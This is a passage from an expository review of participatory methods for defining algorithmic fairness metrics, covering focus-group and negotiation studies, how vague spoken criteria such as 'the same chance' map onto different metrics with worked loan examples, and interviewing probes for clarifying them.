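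The discussions gave the researchers concrete cases. In the first dating group, all three people complained that an app had shown their profile to people outside their stated preferences, and one had received a racist message as a result. They may have influenced one another, but a woman in the other dating group described a similar experience, so the complaint probably didn't arise only from the first group's conversation.

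Participants also found weaknesses in the metrics. One pointed out that a platform could meet its fairness threshold by driving away the people the metric was meant to protect, "because there's no one there". Two who had asked for more varied recommendations worried that variety would expose users to people who would abuse them. No one in their group knew how to resolve this.

The sharpest disagreement was between two artists in the same group of three. One, an illustrator, said that AI-generated art used stolen work and that artists she knew were losing views to it. She thought it would be fairer for Instagram to ban such art. The other made art with AI and said that banning or suppressing it would be unfair to him. In the discussion, they realized that Instagram could not satisfy them both.

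Turning their views into metrics makes the conflict clear. Her metric might be the share of AI-generated images in people's feeds, and his might be the gap in exposure between AI-generated art and other art. The ideal value for both is zero, but a feed with no AI-generated images has the largest possible gap in exposure. Separate interviews would have produced two reasonable criteria, and the conflict might have gone unnoticed until somebody tried to apply both.

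Making the conflict explicit did not resolve it, and Smith and colleagues report no attempt to find a compromise. One may have been possible. The illustrator also complained that users could not opt out of AI-generated images. An opt-out setting would have met that complaint without a ban, but it would not have addressed the theft she described.

The groups did not have to agree on a metric, and nobody computed the ones they proposed. Most participants were white women, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, so the list of concerns is unlikely to be complete. The study is good evidence that people without technical training can propose metrics in 90 minutes and that a group will notice conflicts between them, but it provides little evidence about how to reach a common definition.

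### Nine employees of a microlender

For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with employees of Kiva, an American nonprofit. Kiva's website lets the public lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Lenders choose whom to support, and a recommender system influences which loans they see. Nine employees from five departments took part in three groups of two to four. Each group met online for two one-hour sessions.

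The first session was about search results for a new lender, and the second was about personalized emails to existing lenders. In each, participants listed everything that mattered for fairness and chose the three most important factors. They discussed how prioritizing each factor would affect borrowers, lenders and Kiva's local partners, and described what the resulting page or email would look like. They ended each session by discussing what would indicate the highest level of fairness, a middling level, and failure.

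Participants could type directly onto shared slides. When they preferred to talk, the facilitator took notes and checked with them that the important points were right. This is sensible because people who would rather talk than type still leave a record. But if a facilitator reads out a summary to a group of colleagues and nobody objects, some of them may disagree but not want to argue. The paper does not report whether each person confirmed the notes.

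A conventional metric for such a system would compare how often different kinds of borrowers get their loans funded. The employees raised this, but they also had many other concerns, because Kiva controls only how borrowers appear on the site and in what order, while lenders choose which loans to fund. One employee thought that lenders would favour a borrower with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face, which is "not really fair". Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market moves its vendors between stalls. A third worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved their money. Others feared that personalized recommendations would trap lenders in an echo chamber, although showing people the kind of loan they already like may keep them lending.

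Equal funding rates would not answer any of these concerns. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore use a broader framework from research on workplaces, organizational justice. It covers outcomes and procedures, and adds interactional justice, which concerns whether people are treated and represented with respect. They list these indicators:

| Kind of justice | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Interactional | Borrowers' age, gender and other characteristics; the emotion in their photographs; the depth and quality of the information lenders get |
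| Procedural | Each loan's category, size and time remaining; the share of users who search for themselves instead of relying on recommendations; users' opinions of the algorithmic tools |
| Distributive (outcomes) | Risk to the lender against impact on the borrower; feedback on whether people find the results fair |

Most of these are things to monitor and are not yet metrics. The emotion in a photograph, for example, becomes a metric only when somebody compares the funding rates of smiling and unsmiling borrowers, and even then it needs a threshold. The researchers adopted the three headings while analyzing the transcripts, after finding that the themes fitted them.

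Each of the three groups agreed on three key indicators. The most popular were the conversion of lenders into regular users and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded. But no group could combine its indicators into an overall judgment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One employee suggested experimenting with some initial weights and adjusting them based on the results. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues do not aim for complete agreement or regard the lack of an overall measure as a failure. They plan to put the indicators on a staff dashboard so that people with different responsibilities keep discussing the same figures.

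The popularity of lender conversion is a reason for caution. The employees argued that returning lenders bring more money for borrowers. This is true in total, but conversion could rise while the same borrowers go unfunded, for example if the site attracted lenders by showing them mostly smiling faces. One employee conceded that funding more loans meant "privileging some loans over others". Borrowers might well have chosen a different indicator, but neither borrowers nor lenders took part. According to the paper, privacy rules kept the researchers from contacting lenders, and involving borrowers across the world would raise practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. These obstacles are real, but the resulting list reflects what Kiva's staff think is fair to borrowers, and the staff also have an interest in keeping the organization running.

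### Negotiating one choice

Only *EARN Fairness*, the earlier credit study with 18 participants and eight listed metrics, required a joint decision. Each person first spent an hour alone with a researcher, ranking three favourite metrics, setting thresholds and giving reasons. Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar rankings so that every team would have something to negotiate. One person missed the team session, which left five in the third team. The teams had an hour and could consult the software that explained the metrics. Everyone in a team had to approve its decision, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

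The participants started far apart. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency, including two people who could not choose between the last two. One person preferred equal opportunity and one equalized odds. All three teams nevertheless reached an agreement:

| Team | How it decided | What it agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes narrowed the options, then the team split three to three and discussed reasons | Conditional statistical parity first, with counterfactual fairness as a backup for individuals |
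| 2 | Everyone explained their ranking, nobody changed their mind, a vote failed, and one member proposed a compromise | Conditional statistical parity first, with counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups |
| 3 | Two members led a debate | Counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity |

All three teams wanted to apply conditional statistical parity to subgroups, such as young women, instead of to one feature at a time.

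No team defined a new metric, although the task allowed it. This is weak evidence that groups can't invent metrics, because everyone had just spent an hour ranking the same eight and the software could not calculate any others. Luo and colleagues leave custom metrics to future work. The teams did combine metrics, as many participants in the later credit studies did on their own. Combining has an added appeal for teams because each member can keep a favourite.

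The teams' discussions led to different choices than adding up individual votes would have. Luo and colleagues applied a simple points system to the individual rankings, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. After discussion, however, all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness and only one kept consistency. One reason came up in the first team, where a member argued that consistency is hard to explain because one must first say who counts as a "neighbour". She had not fully worked this out in her individual session, and a points system could not have taken her argument into account.

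### What the agreements left out

The published rankings show what each person gave up. One member of the first team had ranked consistency, the outcome test and equal opportunity, but the agreement she approved includes none of them. Majority voting got her team past its early disagreements quickly, but the result alone doesn't show that she had wanted different metrics.

The second team's compromise is odder. It began with conditional statistical parity, which the woman who proposed the compromise had criticized in her individual session. She said that age affects people's employment and credit history, so it isn't fair to compare applicants only with others in the same position. This is a serious objection, and it applies to any "legitimate" feature that is itself linked to a protected one. She may have changed her mind, or she may have accepted the metric to end a deadlock. The paper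 doesn't establish which, and we can't tell from the agreement alone.

The agreements also leave unclear how the metrics would be used, so two teams that chose the same two metrics could judge a model differently. Suppose a model approves comparable men and women at nearly the same rate, but one applicant in 20 would get a different label if their gender changed. The third team, which put counterfactual fairness first, would presumably test every model for this and object. The first team might not, since the member who suggested its compromise wanted to use counterfactual fairness only after a complaint, to judge the applicant "a second time".

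No team reported a threshold, and thresholds were what members differed on most. In the second team, individual thresholds for gaps between subgroups ranged from 0% to 30%, so a model with a 10-point gap would fail for one member and easily pass for another under a metric both had approved. Choosing a metric without a threshold probably made agreement easier, but it left much of the dispute for someone else to settle.

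The results of small groups also depend heavily on who speaks and who attends. In the third team, two members dominated the debate. Three people supported counterfactual fairness and two supported conditional statistical parity. One member who was absent had ranked conditional statistical parity first, so with everyone present the team might have split evenly, as the first team did.

Different rules would shift these problems without removing them. Requiring unanimity protects people who disagree, but it contributed to the second team's deadlock and can put pressure on whoever holds out. Majority voting avoids deadlock but lets the majority overrule the minority. Luo and colleagues suggest showing everyone's preferences on screen with short reasons, and ask whether names should appear. Anonymity might help people who find it hard to contradict a confident speaker.

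A group is therefore worth convening when an organization needs a single definition, or wants to learn which demands conflict before it builds anything. Interviews are better for finding out what each person thinks. The two work best in sequence, with individual statements first, as in *EARN Fairness*. Smith and colleagues used a simpler version of this safeguard by having people write down their ideas before discussing them. The record of the group's result should include the individual statements and any objections. It might note, for example, that all six members accept a metric, that one would have preferred three others, and that their thresholds range from 0% to 30%. An engineer can do more with this than with a statement that the group reached consensus.

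### Who interprets what the group said

Some critics think none of this addresses the main problem, which is that experts still decide what people's answers mean. For *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) interviewed 29 experts, mostly social or computer scientists, and ran a survey and six workshops with groups at risk of discrimination, such as migrants. They argue that negotiation favours whoever already has more power, and that those who make the technical decisions can easily ignore everyone else.

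Their own procedure shows how hard this is to avoid. Computer scientists first choose suitable measures and split them into simpler parts, and social scientists help turn the parts into plain-language options. Other people then rank those options. When 48 people ranked them for a lending system, they prioritized equal opportunity over demographic parity. This is useful support for the credit studies because it comes from a different team using different materials. But workshop participants had also wanted flexibility and a human to make the final decision, and neither was on the list of options.

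*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that better measurement can make matters worse because an institution that decides which contributions count becomes more efficient at filtering out those that don't fit its categories. The four people left out of the CHI study's analysis are a small example.

Even a faithful interpretation may have no effect. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most participatory work on AI informs or consults people without giving them control. This is also true of the studies in this section. Nobody obliged Instagram to use the creators' metrics or a bank to adopt a team's agreement, and Kiva's staff will decide what to do with the dashboard. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organizations can take up the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. It recommends involving people when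 a city commissions or buys a system, before anyone has fixed its purpose and data. This is a stronger remedy than improving the workshops, because the city can still reject the system at that stage.

Gibin and colleagues propose remedies closer to the workshop. They want experts and lay people to learn from each other, and organizations to reopen the definition of fairness when new kinds of unfairness appear. This learning would help, but the experts would presumably do much of the teaching, and their explanations might steer people, as in the CHI study. Reopening the definition seems more promising because people can then react to what the system has done.

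Experts and organizations may also need some power to refuse, because a group can ask for something that harms people outside it. Smith and colleagues cite an argument that dating apps may sometimes have a duty to override users' stated preferences, because these can reflect and amplify discrimination. Yet some of their own participants thought it unfair when an app ignored preferences. An organization that had promised to implement whatever users asked for would have no good way to handle such a conflict.

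Whoever writes the formula keeps some power over what it means. Even in *EARN Fairness*, the researchers had picked the eight ready-made formulas. The creators in Smith and colleagues' study could ask for anything they liked, but an engineer would then have to decide how to measure "quality". Letting the creators reject the engineer's version would give them back some of that power, provided the platform agreed in advance to respect their decision.

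## How one spoken criterion can yield several metrics

A demand that young people have the same chance of a loan could mean demographic parity or equal opportunity. "Women should have the same chance of a loan as men" has the same two readings, and other metrics also fit the sentence.

### The same chance of a loan

As an illustration, suppose a model has judged 100 men and 100 women. Of the men, 70 are good risks, and the model approves 63 of them along with 9 of the other 30. Of the women, 50 are good risks, and the model approves 45 of them along with 5 of the other 50. "The same chance" could then refer to any of these shares:

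| Share to compare | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants whom the model approves (demographic parity) | 72% | 50% | 22 |
| Good risks whom the model approves (equal opportunity) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Bad risks whom the model approves (predictive equality) | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Approved applicants who are good risks (outcome test) | 87.5% | 90% | 2.5 |

Someone who tolerates a gap of 5 points would call the model unfair if the sentence means demographic parity or predictive equality, and fair if it means equal opportunity or the outcome test.

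Sensible people could hold any of these views. A person who thinks that low pay or biased records explain why fewer women count as good risks will want to compare all applicants. One who thinks that only repayment should count will compare the good risks. Someone who hears "chance" as in "taking a chance on somebody" could compare the bad risks, of whom this bank approves 30% of the men and only 10% of the women. The outcome test is furthest from the wording of the criterion, but it bears on whether women face a stricter standard. If they did, the approved women would tend to repay more reliably than the approved men. The evidence for that is thin here, since one more bad risk among the approved women would cut the gap in repayment rates from 2.5 points to 0.7.

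The readings also measure different things, rather than the same thing more or less precisely. If the model were as strict with bad-risk men as it is with bad-risk women, it would approve three of those men instead of nine, and the gap in approval rates would fall from 22 points to 16. The other 16 points remain because fewer of the women are good risks. Equal opportunity doesn't measure either part of the gap.

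A participant may instead mean that a woman should have the same chance as a man with the same job and savings. Nobody can check that from these counts, because they do not include job or savings.

### "Gender should not matter"

This phrase is looser still, because it could describe how the model works or what it produces. It has at least four readings:

1. Engineers leave gender out of the training data.
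2. The model gives gender no weight.
3. Changing an applicant's gender changes no decision.
4. Men and women get equal results.

A model can satisfy the readings about training, weight and changed decisions and still produce unequal results. Suppose the bank in the illustration approves everyone whose savings exceed a fixed sum, and 72 of the men and 50 of the women have that much. The rule was built without gender, gives it no weight, and would make the same decision about any applicant if their gender changed. Women's approval rate is still 22 points lower than men's. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from 2016, in which Amazon's software left some African American neighbourhoods out of a free delivery service although it did not explicitly use customers' ethnicity. Features that stand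 in for a protected one are called proxies.

Equalizing the results can conflict with the other readings. The most direct way to raise the women's approval rate to 72% is to lower the savings requirement for women until 22 more qualify. The bank would refuse each of those 22 if she were a man, so changing gender now changes at least 11% of the 200 decisions. One participant in the February credit study wanted equal approval rates and also wanted no decision to change with gender. With these applicants, a single savings requirement at the bank's present level cannot achieve both. She would also need to decide whether "equal results" means equal approval rates among all applicants or only among good risks, because the savings rule already approves 90% of good risks of either sex.

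The other readings can also conflict. One February participant asked of gender and similar data, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?", though she could see a use for such data in statistics. Another told Luo and colleagues that the AI should receive gender but "it shouldn't contribute". If the bank never collects gender, nobody can calculate the gap between men and women, so satisfying one reading makes another impossible to check. Ramadan and colleagues point to a similar conflict in European law, which requires bias audits of high-risk AI but mostly prohibits collecting sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity.

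Excluding gender and giving it no weight are equivalent if engineers hold the weight at zero throughout training. They can differ if engineers train the model with gender and set its weight to zero afterwards. Suppose the records understate how reliably women repaid. If women are more likely to work part-time, a model trained without gender may reproduce part of that error by penalizing part-time work. Training with gender can put the error in gender's weight instead, and setting that weight to zero then removes much of the error.

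A model may also give gender a small weight without changing any decision. If applicants need 50 points and being male adds one, gender can change the decision only for applicants within a point of the pass mark, and a test set of 200 may contain no such applicants.

### What a sentence can leave open

Professionals write vague criteria too. Ramadan and colleagues criticize a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background" because it gives no measure of fairness and leaves unclear whether "background" includes income. They want a requirement to specify whom it protects, which traits should not affect the decision, which features may affect it even if using them disadvantages a protected group, and which notion of fairness applies.

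Technical terms can be ambiguous too. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) uses "statistical parity" in one place as another name for demographic parity and in another for a measure of accuracy. An ordinary phrase can also match the name of a metric the speaker doesn't mean. The dancer in the focus groups run by Smith and colleagues defined fairness as "equal opportunity", but her metric was closer to demographic parity.

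A spoken criterion may not specify whom to compare, which applicants to include, which outcome to measure, what counts as similar, how to combine two demands joined by "and", or what a percentage means.

**Whom to compare.** A metric's result can depend on where a group's boundaries are drawn. One February participant said that the usual targets of discrimination are "18 to 25, maybe up to 30", and a model could treat people under 25 well and those between 25 and 30 badly. It is easier to overlook the choice of what to compare the group with. The dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested has one metric that compares a group with the overall average and another that compares it with the most privileged group. The women in the illustration are 22 points behind the men but only 11 behind the overall average of 61%, because their own low rate pulls the average down. If women made up 90%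 of the applicants and each sex's approval rate stayed the same, women would be only 2.2 points behind the average.

**Among which applicants.** The CHI participant who wanted the same chance for foreign workers "regardless good credit or bad credit" could have meant ignoring people's records, or comparing people with good records and people with bad records separately. The word "good" also needs defining. For one February participant, fairness depended less on whether he had had an issue before than on "have I paid or not?" By that standard, a borrower who fell behind and later repaid everything might be a good risk. Suppose ten of the women whom the model refused as bad risks were borrowers like that. The women would then include 60 good risks, and the model would approve 45 of them, or 75%. If the men's figures stayed the same, the model's equal opportunity gap would rise from zero to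 15 percentage points.

A spoken criterion can leave open which outcome to measure. Another February participant imagined two people alike except that one was borrowing for a business and the other for a television, and said that the business borrower "should be given priority". The participant was asking for a difference, so the ideal gap is not zero. Priority could mean that the bank never approves the television loan while refusing the business loan, that the business borrower gets a higher score, or that business loans come first when money is short. A model that ignores the purpose of the loan treats the two people alike, so it meets the first condition but not the second. The third cannot be tested on a model that labels each applicant separately and has no budget to divide.

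A February participant who chose consistency wanted people with "similar characteristics" to be treated the same, but similarity can be measured in several ways. For example, a 30-year-old who wants to borrow 5,000 marks could be compared with a 31-year-old who wants 5,400 and a 55-year-old who wants 5,020. A common method squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. With age in years and the loan in marks, the 31-year-old is at a distance of about 400 and the 55-year-old at about 32, so the 55-year-old is nearer. With the loan in thousands of marks, the distances are about 1.1 and 25, so the 31-year-old is nearer. Programmers usually rescale features to keep the choice of units from deciding the result, but any scale still determines how much a year of age counts relative to a mark of credit.

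When a participant joins two metrics with "and" but sets only one threshold, the threshold could apply to each metric or to their average. The savings rule has a counterfactual deviation of 0 and a demographic parity gap of 22 points. With a threshold of 15%, it fails if each metric must pass, but passes if the participant meant the average, 11. This is a practical problem because participants in the CHI study did set one threshold for a whole combination, such as 40% for the outcome test and counterfactual fairness together.

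"And" can also join features, as when a participant wants no difference "by gender and age". Suppose a model approves 40% of young women, 80% of older women, 80% of young men and 40% of older men, with equal numbers in each group. The approval rate is 60% for women, men, young people and older people, so there is no gap by gender alone or by age alone. The participant may still object to the treatment of young women.

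People who list several criteria may not require a model to meet all of them. Of the thirteen February participants who set rules for combining their criteria, only two required a model to pass every one. The others would accept a certain number of passes or cared only about their top priorities.

### What a percentage means

Suppose a participant will accept a difference of "at most 20%" between men and women, and a model approves 50% of men and 36% of women. The model passes if the participant meant percentage points, because the rates differ by 14 points, but it fails if they meant a relative difference, because the women's rate is 28% lower than the men's. Luo and colleagues mix these two scales in *I think this is fair*, where they describe the American legal benchmark, which is a ratio, as a "20% deviation" and compare it directly with the common 10% standard, which is a difference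 in points.

The same threshold is always at least as strict when read as a relative difference as when read in percentage points. If H is the higher rate and L the lower, the difference is H − L and the relative difference is (H − L)/H. Since H is at most 1, dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. The two readings nearly agree when most applicants succeed and differ widely when few do. If a bank approves 10% of men, a threshold of 20 points would let it refuse every woman, while a relative threshold of 20% would require it to approve at least 8% of women.

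A ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a bank approves 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of approval rates is close to 1, but the bank refuses women twice as often as men. The difference is 2 percentage points in both cases.

In the focus groups, the dancer wanted the average exposure of different groups to be "within 5% of each other", which could mean 5 percentage points or a relative difference of 5%. If one group's posts reach 10% of users on average and another's reach 8%, the gap is 2 percentage points, but the second group's reach is 20% lower. They would meet the first standard and fail the second. The percentage could also be of all users or of each creator's own followers, and a creator could reach most of her followers but hardly anyone else.

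A dating app user wanted everyone's recommendations to score at least "50% diversity", which could plausibly be measured in several ways. Suppose an app sorts its users into four groups and recommends ten profiles: seven from one group, two from another, one from a third and none from the fourth. Three of the four groups appear, which is 75%. Of the 45 possible pairs of profiles, 23 combine different groups, which is 51%. Both measures meet the user's threshold, but the share of profiles from outside the largest group is only 30%, which does not.

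Sometimes a participant's thresholds don't cover every score. One February participant said that a model is fair if it meets 80 to 100% of her conditions, "partially fair" at 70 to 79%, and unfair below 59%. That leaves no verdict from 59% up to 70%. A model could easily score in that gap, because the February prototype scored procedural criteria by the share of rules that the model followed. For example, a model that follows three rules out of five scores 60%. With five rules, no model can be "partially fair", because the possible scores go up in steps of 20 percentage points.

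Such a score also treats all rules as equally important. Someone who accepts a 20% deviation on five rules might be thinking of a model that wrongly gives some weight to the telephone, but the score is the same if the broken rule is the one about gender. A model that breaks one rule in five has a deviation of exactly 20%. It should pass, since a threshold is the most unfairness a person will accept. But according to the February paper's appendix, the prototype called a model fair only if its deviation was less than the threshold, so this one would fail.

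### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Software developers have long faced the same problem when they ask customers what a program should do. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi simulated 34 interviews in which customers told an analyst what software they wanted. They collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. Sometimes he could not understand a remark or reconcile it with what he already knew. Other times he saw several plausible meanings, or settled on a wrong one.

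A misunderstanding is most dangerous when the wrong meaning is plausible, because the listener sees no reason to ask. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing with a movement that could change. The analyst assumed that she meant the frequency of the movement, and learned that she meant its direction only when she described the controls. A researcher who hears "the same chance" and immediately thinks of demographic parity runs the same risk, but the participant may never say anything that exposes the mistake.

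In interviews with experts from fields outside computing, 7% of the ambiguous remarks were misunderstandings that the analyst did not notice at the time. In interviews with software engineers, the figure was 1%. The true shares are probably higher because these counts include only mistakes that came to light later in the conversation, and Ferrari and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. In *Interview review*, Ferrari and Gnesi (2018) found a considerable number of previously unnoticed ambiguities by reviewing recorded interviews.

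Sometimes a person intends more than one reading. A customer who wanted an application "connected to a social network" could have meant that it should contain its own network or link to existing ones. When the analyst asked which, the customer said "both". Likewise, a participant who says that gender should not matter may want the model to ignore gender and also produce equal approval rates, even if the bank cannot easily provide both.

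Ambiguity can be useful for this reason. Another customer wanted to know how long he would wait for a bus and where the bus was. The analyst could not see why the location mattered. The customer wanted to know whether traffic was causing the delay, so that he could choose another way to travel. Ferrari and colleagues judged that more than nine in ten of the ambiguities they found helped to reveal something unsaid. They were classifying their own conversations, so the figure is probably too high, but it is plausible that ambiguity can help in this way. In the fairness case, an unclear remark about gender may be the first sign that someone is worried about past discrimination as well as the model.

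*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that language models asked to spot ambiguous software requirements also flagged many that were merely complicated, and had trouble saying where the ambiguity lay. A researcher with a long list of possible readings could likewise see ambiguity in a fairness criterion that is only complicated. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) uses a sensible test, which treats a suspicious word only as a sign of possible ambiguity and then checks whether readers with different background knowledge actually interpret the requirement differently. A researcher could test a fairness criterion this way by asking a statistician and a loan officer to each write down what they would calculate.

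Some ambiguities also don't affect whether a particular model passes. With a threshold of 20%, the model fails on the 200 applicants whether the participant meant percentage points or a relative difference, since the gap is 22 points, or 31% in relative terms. But the next model might pass under one reading and fail under the other.

### Vague words, undecided speakers and broad values

A criterion may be unclear because the speaker worded it poorly or because they haven't decided exactly what they mean. Linguists distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, underspecification and subjectivity, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) measures how "soft" a description is by the diversity of valid interpretations it permits. These distinctions concern the wording, but what the speaker has decided matters just as much in a fairness session.

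A speaker may know exactly what she wants but express it badly. Ferrari and colleagues describe a customer who wanted an app that would show a wall in a new colour "taking light into account". He meant that the app should preserve the shading caused by the room's lighting, and saying so solved the problem. Similarly, a participant may have percentage points in mind all along but say only "at most 20%".

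Other speakers have not made up their minds. A physician in the same study first said that his software should reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists, but then described family doctors prescribing the wrong drugs, a problem that did not fit that aim. When the analyst pointed this out, he hesitated for ten seconds and decided that the main aim was to help those doctors recognize severe conditions. Until then, he had no settled aim for the analyst to discover. Two dating app users in Smith and colleagues' study struggled to choose a threshold, and one spoke of "arbitrary numbers". Recording a precise figure for them would misrepresent what they think.

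A value may also be deliberately broad, in which case a metric can provide evidence about fairness but not define it. Two February participants rejected a single fixed threshold because they thought the acceptable amount of unfairness depended on the situation. The dating app user who mentioned arbitrary numbers also feared that developers would satisfy a metric and then stop caring about experiences it did not capture.

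In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give good reasons to leave room for such views. They describe fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They cite a philosopher's four understandings of equal opportunity and think metrics that compare groups could express at most one or two of them. They also argue that many disputes about metrics are really disputes about values.

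Their best-known example is the COMPAS score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true, and choosing between them depended on what one thought a fair score should do. People could have the same argument about the 200 loan applicants. The bank can say that approved men and women are almost equally likely to be good risks, and a critic can answer that it approves bad-risk men three times as often as bad-risk women.

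*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) suggests that when people divide up an abstract concept in different ways, it can help to know what a speaker is contrasting it with. Someone who contrasts fairness with prejudice may want the model to ignore gender, while someone who contrasts it with inherited disadvantage may want equal results.

If Jacobs and Wallach are right, a researcher can reasonably decide whether to compare each applicant with five neighbours or ten, but should not decide for a participant whether past repayment should count. It is less clear who should decide whether to measure loans in marks or in thousands of marks, because this seemingly technical choice can determine whether age or loan size makes two people similar. Jacobs and Wallach accept that measurement also involves values, and they regard the similarity of two people as itself contested.

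It can be hard to tell these cases apart, as with the participant whose bands left a gap. She may have said 59 when she meant 69. She may not have decided what to think of a model that meets 60% of her conditions. Or she may have wanted somebody to judge such a model on its circumstances, since she also said that the threshold could depend on what a bank considers acceptable. Extending "unfair" up to 69% would correct a slip of the tongue, but it would invent an opinion for her if she was undecided and overrule her if she wanted the case left to judgement.

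## Follow-up questions that clarify without steering

A probe is a follow-up question that asks what a person meant. A researcher could have asked the participant with the gap in her bands, "What would you call a model that meets 65% of your conditions?" Asking "So 65% would be unfair?" would also expose the gap, but it encourages her to agree.

Survey designers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, when they and psychologists developed cognitive interviewing to test draft questions. An interviewer asks a volunteer a draft question, then finds out how the volunteer understood it and reached an answer. *Cognitive Interviewing* (Willis, 1999) is a practical guide to the method. In a fairness session the roles are reversed, because the participant supplies the sentence and the researcher has to check his own understanding of it. The interviewer's probes are easy to reuse there, but findings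 about their effects are less certain to apply because they come from tests of survey questions.

### What people write when nobody follows up

Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analyzed 3,697 written answers from a July 2021 German survey that asked no follow-up questions. Respondents read a short story about a computer program used for decisions in banking, criminal justice, hiring or unemployment services, rated how fair this was, and then explained their rating. The survey gave them no definition of fairness and no metrics to choose from.

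Half the answers had 12 words or fewer. Szafran and Bach sorted the answers into 23 categories, and an answer could belong to several. The most common point, made in 745 answers, was that people are too individual to compare or generalize about. Respondents also wrote that data cannot capture a whole life (600 answers), that only humans should decide about humans (513), and that the people involved should talk to each other (388). Only 11 answers mentioned the risk of repeating historical bias against particular groups.

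These concerns are more varied than those recorded in the credit studies, whose participants had studied the model's features before saying what fairness meant. The stories may have prompted some of these concerns, because they varied how much say a human had in the decision. Still, researchers who start from a list of metrics are unlikely to hear that a bank should talk to its applicants.

The answers contain almost none of the detail needed to define a metric. One respondent wrote "Computers make mistakes!" and may have meant that programs make too many mistakes, that the mistakes hurt the wrong people, or that nobody corrects them. Another wrote, "Every person is different and reacts differently." A bank could respond to that by collecting more information about each applicant, having an employee review every refusal, or giving up predictions altogether, and the respondent might have objected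 to two of the three. Szafran and Bach could not place 293 answers in any category, including one that read "Feeling."

People were asked in the survey why they had given a rating, not what would make the program fair. But one follow-up question, such as "What would the bank have to do differently?", would have brought many of these answers closer to a criterion.

### Kinds of probe

These are the main kinds, with wording for a session about loans:

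| Probe | Example | What it can bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How would you explain that rule to a friend?" | Whether a word such as "chance" matters or was just the first to hand |
| Example | "Can you describe someone who would be treated unfairly?" | Whom the person has in mind |
| Counterexample | "Could a bank keep your rule and still be unfair?" | Conditions the person has not mentioned |
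| Comparison | "These two applicants differ only in age. Should they get the same answer?" | Which differences matter |
| Reason | "Why does that seem unfair to you?" | The purpose behind the rule |
| Confidence | "How sure are you about 5%?" | Whether a figure reflects a settled view |

Willis's guide covers asking for paraphrases, reasons, confidence and the meaning of a term. *What do you think it means?* (2024), a paper on improving measures in health research, includes a useful variant, asking how two similar terms differ. A researcher could ask a participant who keeps saying both "equal" and "the same" whether the two terms differ. Asking about examples and counterexamples depends less on vocabulary, and it suits fairness well because people often find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule.

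Thinking aloud is the least intrusive technique. The interviewer asks the person to say whatever comes to mind while working on the task, and says little more than "tell me what you're thinking" when the person falls silent. Willis recommends having people practice first, for example by counting the windows in their home and describing what they picture as they count. The technique can turn up things the interviewer would never have asked about. But many people just answer the question and stop, while others wander off the subject. Thinking aloud also makes people think harder than usual, which may change their answers.

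Interviewers usually probe straight after an answer, while the person still remembers how they arrived at it. If interviewers wait until the end, people may have forgotten and may, in Willis's words, "fabricate an explanation".

### How probes change answers

Participants draw inferences from follow-up questions. If an interviewer asks what someone meant by a good answer, that person may conclude that something was wrong with it.

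Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003), in *Inside the Black Box*, looked for evidence of this in 20 cognitive interviews by four experienced interviewers. They separated probes that followed a sign of trouble, such as "I don't know how to answer that", from probes that followed an adequate answer with no such sign. Four independent judges then read the exchanges in which a respondent described a problem with the survey question. At least one judge agreed there was a problem in 23 of the 29 exchanges where the probe had followed a sign of trouble (79%), and in 14 of the 26 where it had not (54%). At least two judges agreed in 55% and 27% of these exchanges, respectively.

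One exchange shows how an unprompted probe can go wrong. A man said that AIDS was an extremely serious threat to a person's health, which was an acceptable answer. When the interviewer asked what he thought the question was asking, he said he was "kind of confused maybe" and that the answer depended on a person's size and health. The interviewer suggested that he had taken the question to be about the chances of dying, or how fast the disease would progress. The man said only "Mmhm," and the interviewer recorded this interpretation as his, though the interviewer had supplied it.

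The numbers are small, and the gap between 79% and 54% only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The probes also were not assigned at random. People who had already shown signs of trouble were more likely to have a real problem, so the judges' agreement doesn't prove that the other probes created imaginary ones. Garas and colleagues say only that respondents may have been going along with the interviewer.

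When asking about fairness, a researcher should probe fluent answers as well as hesitant ones, because a participant can say "the same chance" without hesitation even though the phrase could match several metrics.

A better approach is for the researcher to say at the start that everyone gets the same follow-ups, however clear their answers are, so that a question isn't taken as a sign of a bad answer. It also helps to expect that most probes won't reveal a problem. In the interviews that Garas and colleagues studied, only about one in ten of the probes about meaning that they could assess revealed a specific problem. The other nine are of little use for testing a questionnaire, but they are useful for recording a fairness notion because each confirms an interpretation that would otherwise be a guess.

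### Putting cases in front of people

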